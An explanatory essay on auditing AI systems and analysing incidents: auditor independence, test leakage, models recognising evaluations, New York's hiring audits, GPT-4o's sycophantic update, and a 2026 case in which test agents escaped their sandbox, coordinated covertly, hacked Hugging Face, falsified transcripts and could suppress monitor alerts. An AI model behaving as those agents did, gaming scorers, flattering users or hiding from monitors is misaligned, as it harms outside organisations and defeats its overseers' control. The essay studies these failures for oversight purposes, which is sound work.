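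Anthropic made the opposite trade-off. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that in mid-September Anthropic announced a first-of-its-kind embedded evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will have employee-like access. But Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. A firm that earns money when businesses adopt a product has a reason to avoid finding that the product is unsafe. Neither company's press release addressed this conflict.

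### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor can depend on a company without taking its money. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but the companies give it access to unreleased models and let it use their products without paying for all the computing power. METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

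Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He says The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

Companies also control the timetable. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, five business days for testing, but SecureBio received four. A voluntary standard among evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

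This pressure should be weaker after launch, when no release date depends on the result. METR took advantage of this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses companies rather than single models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whatever the release schedule. The participating companies gave METR information about how they use and monitor AI, and access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. But they also decided which non-public information METR could publish.

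*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited or auditing a company they have worked for. It also recommends standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and new ways to pay for audits. For example, companies could pay into a common fund that chooses the auditor.

Complete separation between evaluators and AI companies is probably unrealistic for now. The head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on safety in the nuclear industry, expects that anyone with enough expertise will have had some contact with the companies. Disclosure at least lets readers take such ties into account. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors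 cover conflicts of interest and waiting periods.

### Undefined measures and high costs

Even an independent auditor with full access has to know what counts as a failure. Participants in NIST's workshops said that it is often unclear what to monitor and how, and that people lack guidance on what to do when they find something abnormal.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy. It provides interview questions for everyone involved with a system, from managers to the people it affects, along with a rubric of good practice and a template for the final report. The researchers tried these on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. The early results were favourable, but the researchers did the pilot assessments themselves and say that larger studies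 are needed.

A shared rubric helps two auditors look for the same things, but someone still has to decide how many bad answers to people in distress are too many. If the company decides after seeing the results, it can choose a threshold that it passes. It is better for the company to write down its measures and thresholds beforehand and for the auditor to be free to reject them or add others, an approach that *Frontier AI Auditing* also favours.

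Cost limits how often this work can be done. If Apollo's six people work full-time, they will spend 24 person-months over four months checking four claims about one company. Repeating the work every six months would keep four people busy all year. A frontier developer can easily afford that, but so few organisations are qualified that there may not be enough auditors. Rao and colleagues add that monitoring long tasks by AI agents is especially expensive, and that involving people raises the cost further.

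A developer's customers could share some of the expense of auditing. If an auditor has examined the developer's model and published exactly which version, filters and settings the result covers, thousands of retailers can rely on that result. Each retailer then has to pay only for an audit of its own instructions, tools and documents.

### Why repeated tests lose value

An auditor who comes back every year would like to reuse last year's test, so that the results are comparable. But tests wear out.

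One reason is that test questions leak into training data. Suppose a safety test has 500 requests and a model mishandles 4% of requests like these, so the test should find 20 failures. If 300 of the requests have leaked and the model has learned to handle those perfectly, the test finds only 8 failures among the other 200. The measured failure rate is then 1.6%, although the model is no safer with real users.

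Keeping test questions secret helps auditors. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry group MLCommons runs privately, with reserve sets of prompts that it can rotate in. In a related arrangement with Google DeepMind, the developer can't see the evaluator's prompts. Rotation makes it harder to compare results from year to year, because the new questions may be easier or harder. An auditor can correct for this by testing the same unchanged model on both the old and new questions.

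Tests also become too easy, as Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability did. When every new model passes, a test can't distinguish a model that barely has a dangerous ability from one that is far more capable. Harder tests take experts a long time to write, and the next model may pass those too.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports how often models took covert actions, meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to a task. After researchers from OpenAI and Apollo trained the models to reason about rules against such behaviour before acting, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from the models getting better at noticing evaluations.

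A little algebra shows why this matters. Let *g* be the share of tests that the model recognises, and assume that it never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves in a fraction *f* of the situations that it takes to be real, then

measured rate = (1 − *g*) × *f*, which gives *f* = measured rate / (1 − *g*)

With a measured rate of 0.4%, the rate in real use (*f*) is 0.8% if the model recognises half of the tests and 4% if it recognises 90% of them. These values for the share of tests recognised (*g*) are invented, and a model that recognises a test may behave no differently. But without an estimate of *g*, the 0.4% could greatly understate the rate in real use.

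Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that the field is losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for the sake of long-term goals. Both could be right, since Mallen is describing current models' goals, while Selsam is describing how well anyone will be able to measure them.

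An audit after launch has an advantage over the launch review because the auditor can examine records of real use, which a model is less likely to classify as a test. Apollo's claim about internal use depends on such records. For a public product, however, the records are customers' conversations, so getting this better evidence about the model reduces customers' privacy.

### Acting on a finding

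One participant in NIST's workshops asked who can act if monitoring finds a problem. Auditors usually can't act on what they find. After the summer pilot, OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

Specific flaws are relatively easy to deal with after launch. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's testing body found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, including through tests of the released product. A developer can usually repair such a flaw while its customers keep working. But if an auditor finds that the model itself is unsafe, the developer may have to withdraw it, which harms everyone who has built something on it.

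Some steps fall between a patch and a withdrawal, such as removing one tool or limiting a feature to vetted customers. These are easier to take if the parties have agreed on them before anyone knows the audit's result. The retailer could decide in January that if auditors find the assistant paying more than 1% of excluded refunds, staff will take over all refunds within a day. The retailer would then have to keep enough staff who can process refunds, which costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

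At frontier developers, the board committee described in the White House Accord could insist on a remedy. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes sending the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. A board can halt a product, but it answers to shareholders who may lose money if it does, so a regulator with the same report would be a useful check.

### New York City's compulsory hiring audits

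Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required annual, independent bias audits of automated tools that employers use to replace or substantially assist human decisions about hiring or promotion. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities:

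impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. For tools that give scores, auditors use the share of each group scoring above the median. Under a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

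For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates for 13. An outsider can't tell whether the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in decisions to be covered. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law.

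Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer with a bad result also had an incentive to conclude that the law didn't apply to it.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% did not reach the right department.

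These are mostly enforcement failures. Few rejected applicants know that software was involved, so enforcement that relies on their complaints will miss most violations. Without changing the audit, the city could inspect more employers, train its helpline staff and require every employer to state whether it uses a covered tool.

The audit would have weaknesses even if the law were perfectly enforced. The law doesn't require a new audit when the vendor retrains the tool, so an employer can rely on the old version's results until the year is up. The ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, and they don't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Nobody knows whether the audits have made hiring fairer, because so few employers have published one.

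Local Law 144 is therefore good evidence that a duty to audit achieves little when companies decide whether it applies to them and nobody checks, but much weaker evidence against annual audits themselves. Illinois, which will require audits of frontier developers from 2028, should find enforcement easier because these companies are few and easy to identify, although their models change far more often than once a year.

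## What does analysis after an incident add to routine audits?

New York's hiring audits apply the same test to every covered tool, whether or not anyone has complained. An incident analysis starts with one known failure, and investigators look for its causes in the system, the staff and the earlier reviews.

Suppose the appliance retailer's assistant reveals a customer's address to a stranger. An auditor who samples 300 conversations would probably miss such a rare event, and if she found it, she might only count it as one failure. An investigator would ask how the address got into the conversation, and might discover that the memory feature had merged two accounts with the same surname. The retailer would then know which other customers were at risk, which it can't learn from a failure rate.

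An audit misses whatever its designers didn't specify. New York's audits can't find bias by age because the ratios don't cover it. An incident analysis, in turn, covers only harm that someone noticed. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 100 refunds a month and wrongly grants another 100. If 30 of the refused customers complain and none of the overpaid ones do, the retailer's incident file will contain 30 wrongful refusals and no wrongful payments. A manager who relied on the file would loosen the assistant's rules and lose even more money.

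Investigators also know the outcome when they judge a decision. Suppose a monitor raises 200 alerts in a month and staff correctly dismiss 199 of them. Their one mistake will look obvious afterwards, because nobody rereads the other 199. To judge the decision fairly, an investigator needs to know how many similar alerts were harmless and how disruptive it would have been to stop work for all of them.

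### Four questions about the earlier review

An incident tests the last review as well as the system. Four questions help to find out where that review went wrong:

| Question | Example of a "no" at the retailer | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Was the failure in scope? | Nobody had counted misleading warranty answers as failures | Widen the definition of failure |
| Was it tested? | Privacy was on the list, but staff tested it only in English | Write the missing tests |
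| Did the test detect it? | Staff tried to trick the assistant into a refund, but the marking program passed a bad reply | Improve the marking, or run more tests |
| Was the warning acted on? | A tester reported an odd refund, and a manager launched anyway | Change who decides, and what evidence can stop a launch |

All four questions are worth asking even after a "no", because people sometimes notice a problem that no test was designed to detect. The answers also help a company avoid the wrong repair. If a manager overruled a tester, writing more tests won't help much. If all four answers are yes, then the company's response was too weak or too slow, or the company knew about the risk and accepted it.

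### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

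OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, gives enough detail to answer the four questions.

OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. But the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users and sensitive topics such as suicide, so sycophancy could not stop a release.

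None of OpenAI's tests before release measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

**Detection.** The automated test results generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. That trial was poorly suited to finding this fault, because people often enjoy flattery. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI uses as one measure of success in its trials. A model that had learned to please raters would therefore tend to do well in such a trial. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

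OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good metrics and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong. Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting its metrics over the people who had used the model.

He is probably right, though the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. The testers' unease was strong evidence if they had complained only about this update, but weak evidence if they had felt vaguely uneasy about all five and the other four had turned out fine. OpenAI's account doesn't cover how testers reacted to the earlier updates.

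The cause also shows the need to test an update as a whole. This update combined several changes, including the new signal, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations, and to let volunteers try some models early.

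The company has at least partly kept its promise about testing, since its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, includes results on sycophancy. It has also published safety results for several smaller updates, although in one case they came weeks after the update. The promise of early trials is hard to assess because OpenAI committed to them only "in some cases".

There is also some evidence for the promise to block launches. ITPro reports that OpenAI won't release its next Astra model because the new agent didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. That reason is behavioural, but the company was already looking for the problem. The most important promise for preventing another GPT-4o episode is that testers' doubts can stop a launch even when the metrics are good. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the evidence would be a launch that didn't happen, and OpenAI would have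 to explain why.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal testing, not from a released product. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, chiefly a research model that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, but without the filters applied to customers' requests. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment, but agents found ways to communicate with each other, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

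Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. When the agents couldn't find a legitimate solution, they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI let them keep trying for far longer than its products allow.

The trouble had started well before July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records these warnings:

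| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were still unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
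| 5 July | A shared service had failed, and staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | Staff rebuilt the service and closed the known weaknesses, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and, the next day, connected them to the break-in |

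By 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents were back on the internet.

### Which reviews should have caught it?

The hacking test was designed to measure what the models could do to a target, not what they would do to everything else. OpenAI also had monitors that checked models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI has since made this monitoring compulsory for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

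The security of the sealed environment was in scope, and OpenAI says it had tested and validated that security. The tests missed unknown flaws in the supporting software. The fix here is better testing and more barriers, so that one unknown flaw isn't enough to allow an escape. OpenAI now plans to have its models attack its research environments continuously.

Detection worked at least partly, since people or monitors noticed the agents' behaviour in May, June and early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and the table supports that description. The main failure was in the fourth question.

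The response to the outage was itself a small incident analysis. Staff worked out how the agents had taken control of the service, fixed the weakness that had allowed it, and restored the service. They could also have asked why agents with separate tasks were working together, and whether the agents had done so before. A search for earlier cases might well have led them to the internal team that had seen the message board in May.

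Even without a precedent, the responders should have been alarmed that supposedly isolated agents had taken control of a service the agents shared. OpenAI now says that some of the early signals should have prompted a faster response. It also calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. The responders were dealing with an outage as well, so it was natural to concentrate on getting the service running again.

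*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) claims that OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. During the investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident. If the deployed version benefits from that work, it should do well on the same incident, but it may do less well on others. A better test would use incidents that the monitor's designers hadn't studied.

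An earlier alert would also have been useless without someone willing to stop the test, as the events of 27 June showed, so the new rules on escalation may matter more than the monitors. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. In June, someone had to make the case for stopping. OpenAI is also defining which teams must respond and who can approve a restart. The pause rule will cause some unnecessary pauses, and if there are many, staff will be tempted to declare false alarms too readily.

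### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

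Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the program that scored them worked, whereas OpenAI's technical report describes them looking for solutions to steal. Many agents already had an answer but wrongly thought the scorer would reject it because they had obtained it by cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check. OpenAI's shorter account, published the same day, also mentions this motive. The motive affects the repair, because hiding the answers more securely would do little to stop agents that already have them.

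The evidence was hard to trust because agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. There was also far too much of it to read, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They couldn't have done the work in the time they had without AI help, but about 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers found that the model sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

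OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The outside investigators could therefore explain a great deal about the agents but very little about OpenAI's staff. Only OpenAI has examined why staff who saw the message board in May and June didn't stop the tests, and it says that review is continuing.

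METR took no payment, apart from about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, but the researchers state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they admit that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. They praise OpenAI for its openness, and the company invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out.

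### Looking back for similar events

A look-back review partly corrects the bias toward harm that somebody noticed, because the investigators now know what to look for in the old records.

OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs and found a breach of an Australian government health website, at least six other attempted breaches, and cases in which agents had hidden mistakes or invented data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Anthropic similarly disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

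| Event | When it happened | How it came to light | When the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic's own disclosure, nine days after OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through a shared service | 26 May | An internal team saw some of it at the time, and the later investigation reconstructed the rest | August |
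| An OpenAI agent got past access limits on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | OpenAI's look-back review | To the Australian government on 10 September |
| OpenAI's agents used the US Census Bureau's and the SEC's public data in unintended ways | Summer | OpenAI's look-back review | 25 September |
| An agent, apparently OpenAI's, tried to hack the US Education Department's civil rights site and failed | Summer | Transluce, an outside research group | Transluce reported it on 25 September, while OpenAI was still investigating |

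These gaps are upper limits on how long the events went unnoticed, because a company may have known about an event for weeks before disclosing it. For the Medicare portal, the gap is between 10 and 15 weeks. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reports that OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI didn't disclose some incidents as quickly as it would have liked and was dealing with the most severe first.

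Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* points out that the events also differ greatly in seriousness. An agent used login details it found online to get the Census Bureau data, but that data was already public. None of the American cases involved a confirmed breach. But Transluce says the agents in the cases it examined had ordinary research tasks unrelated to hacking, which suggests the behaviour wasn't limited to tests that asked for it.

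Transluce's discovery also shows that one search is unlikely to find everything. If two people search independently, their overlap gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose the retailer looks for refunds that its assistant shouldn't have paid. One employee searches the transcripts and finds *n*₁ = 40, another checks the bank records and finds *n*₂ = 30, and *m* = 20 cases appear on both lists. Then

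estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The second employee found 20 of the first one's 40 cases, so she probably found about half of all the cases. She found 30 in total, which suggests that there are about 60. Together the two have found 50, so about 10 are probably still missing. This estimate is too low if some cases are easy for everyone to find and others are hard, which is likely when both searchers have studied the same incident. Ecologists use this method to count fish, and an auditor could use it to check a developer's look-back review.

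### Candour and liability

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing, violating the state's unfair competition law, and that the testing was a public nuisance. He wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties. No court has ruled on the claims.

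Much of the state's case comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company told the state about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of its agents in tests. Bonta now refers to "80 known incidents". Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says that he also cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI's spokesperson offers the technical and independent reports as evidence that the company takes the problem seriously.

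OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, while Bonta's office calls it "entirely foreseeable" in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An honest analysis tends to support the office's description, because it is meant to identify where someone could have prevented the harm. Engineers read OpenAI's statement that early signals should have triggered a faster response as a lesson, but lawyers read it as an admission.

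Here is a simple way to see what this does to a company's incentives. Suppose that disclosing an incident adds *L* to a company's expected legal costs. If it stays silent, there is a chance *q* that the incident comes out anyway, and it then pays a larger cost *C* for having hidden it. Looking only at the money, the company discloses if

*q* × *C* > *L*

If *L* is $10 million and *C* is $50 million, the company discloses when the chance of discovery is above 20%. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it, so OpenAI had little chance of staying hidden. But if an agent misbehaves inside the company's own network, outsiders may never find out. Legal risk therefore most discourages disclosure of incidents that the public could not learn about otherwise.

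The state still has good reasons to sue. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent incidents, and part of the case concerns reassuring statements that Bonta considers deceptive. If he's right, letting such statements go would also damage candour. Some disclosure is compulsory anyway, because California already sets deadlines for reporting critical incidents. The court-ordered changes and the loss of profits probably worry OpenAI more than the fines. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would come to only $200,000 each if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, though it could count differently, for example by the number of people misled.

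Public accounts can also be wrong when officials have limited information. When a coalition of attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said that the company had "released" an experimental model. By OpenAI's account, the model never left internal testing. The difference matters for deciding which review failed, because a better launch review wouldn't have helped if the model was never launched.

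### How aviation separates investigation from blame

Aviation has dealt with the same conflict for decades. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets international rules on accident investigation, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), regulates airlines and manufacturers. The NTSB can demand evidence, but it can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft. It makes recommendations, and the FAA has to respond to them.

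Federal law bars the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The underlying facts can still be used, so victims can sue an airline and the FAA can penalise it, but they have to build their case from the maintenance records, the wreckage and the witnesses. The rule is meant to let people speak openly to investigators while keeping the airline legally accountable.

Pilots and controllers can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. If a pilot accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. This brings in reports of near misses that people would otherwise have little reason to mention.

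Copying the American rule exactly wouldn't have changed California's suit, because the state wants penalties and a court order, not damages, and relies on OpenAI's own reports, not an independent board's. A version for AI would have to protect a company's voluntary safety reports, or at least the parts that analyse what went wrong, while leaving the logs and internal messages available to the courts. Lawmakers would need to define the protected material carefully, because a company could otherwise put embarrassing facts into a safety report just to keep them from a judge.

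AI incidents are also harder to investigate than plane crashes. A plane crash is hard to hide, and every airliner carries recorders built to survive one. An AI developer decides what to log and how long to keep it, and in the Hugging Face case the agents tampered with some of the records. Aircraft designs also stay in service for decades, so a report that takes 18 months is still useful when it comes out. With a major model release about every 110 days, an 18-month AI investigation would end about five releases later. Publishing preliminary facts within about 30 days, as aviation investigators usually do, would suit AI better.

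### Incident databases

Aviation investigators can compare each accident with thousands of earlier ones. AI has public collections of incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports. These collections can show that a kind of failure keeps happening, and a retailer could search them for ideas about what to test. But relying on news biases them toward harms that someone noticed and a journalist found interesting. They also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many uses went well. And a news story rarely has enough detail to answer the four questions.

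Companies hold the better records. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of worrying behaviour and a framework for tracking and disclosing such cases, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *OpenAI thừa nhận sai sót của các mô hình AI*. If other developers used the same categories, researchers could compare incidents across companies. For now, each company decides what counts as an incident, so a company may list more incidents only because it looks harder for them.

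### Should AI have an independent investigator?

An independent investigator would be a public body, like the NTSB, with the power to demand records from a developer after a serious incident. The outside work on Hugging Face is the best available evidence on whether AI needs such an investigator.

OpenAI chose the dates and the topics, and its choices excluded how staff had handled the warnings, which is where the most serious failure seems to have been. An investigator with legal powers could have asked about that and checked whether the repairs worked, and wouldn't have had to worry about being invited back.

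A public investigator could also see patterns across companies. ITPro reports that the "misconfigurations" behind incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI trace to one testing firm, Irregular. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. When three companies investigate separately, each may fix its own setup without learning that the others had the same problem. A shared investigator could have warned the others after the first case.

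There are also good arguments against having an outside body investigate incidents. The company's own staff can begin within minutes, and they have to begin that quickly during a live attack. An outside body would arrive later and need time to understand the systems. It would also compete for a very small pool of experts, many of whom have ties to the companies. Its files would hold trade secrets, customers' conversations and descriptions of unfixed security flaws, which would make it an attractive target for hackers.

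A more basic objection is that compulsion could make companies less forthcoming. Wijk and colleagues got unredacted transcripts, helpful researchers and two extra visits from a company that wanted them there. A developer facing an official investigator might answer only the exact question, with a lawyer present. Aviation suggests this problem is manageable, since manufacturers routinely help the NTSB. But they do so under rules that everyone has had decades to learn to trust, and they know that refusing would have serious consequences for them.

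The amount of work also limits how many incidents such a body could investigate. Three researchers spent six days on site and used about $400,000 worth of computing to study roughly one week of one incident. At the same rate, OpenAI's 80 cases would take 1,440 person-days on site and $32 million of computing, for one company alone. Most of the 80 were probably much simpler, but an investigator would still have to choose which ones to study.

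The case for an investigator is therefore strongest for a few severe incidents a year, such as agents breaking into another organisation's systems. Developers could handle the rest themselves and report them in a common format, and auditors could check a sample of the reports. In the severe cases, the company would contain the damage and preserve the records, and the investigator would decide what to examine. A small investigative body wouldn't need to match the developers' expertise in everything. For example, to find out why nobody stopped the tests on 27 June, it would mostly have needed to interview the people on call.
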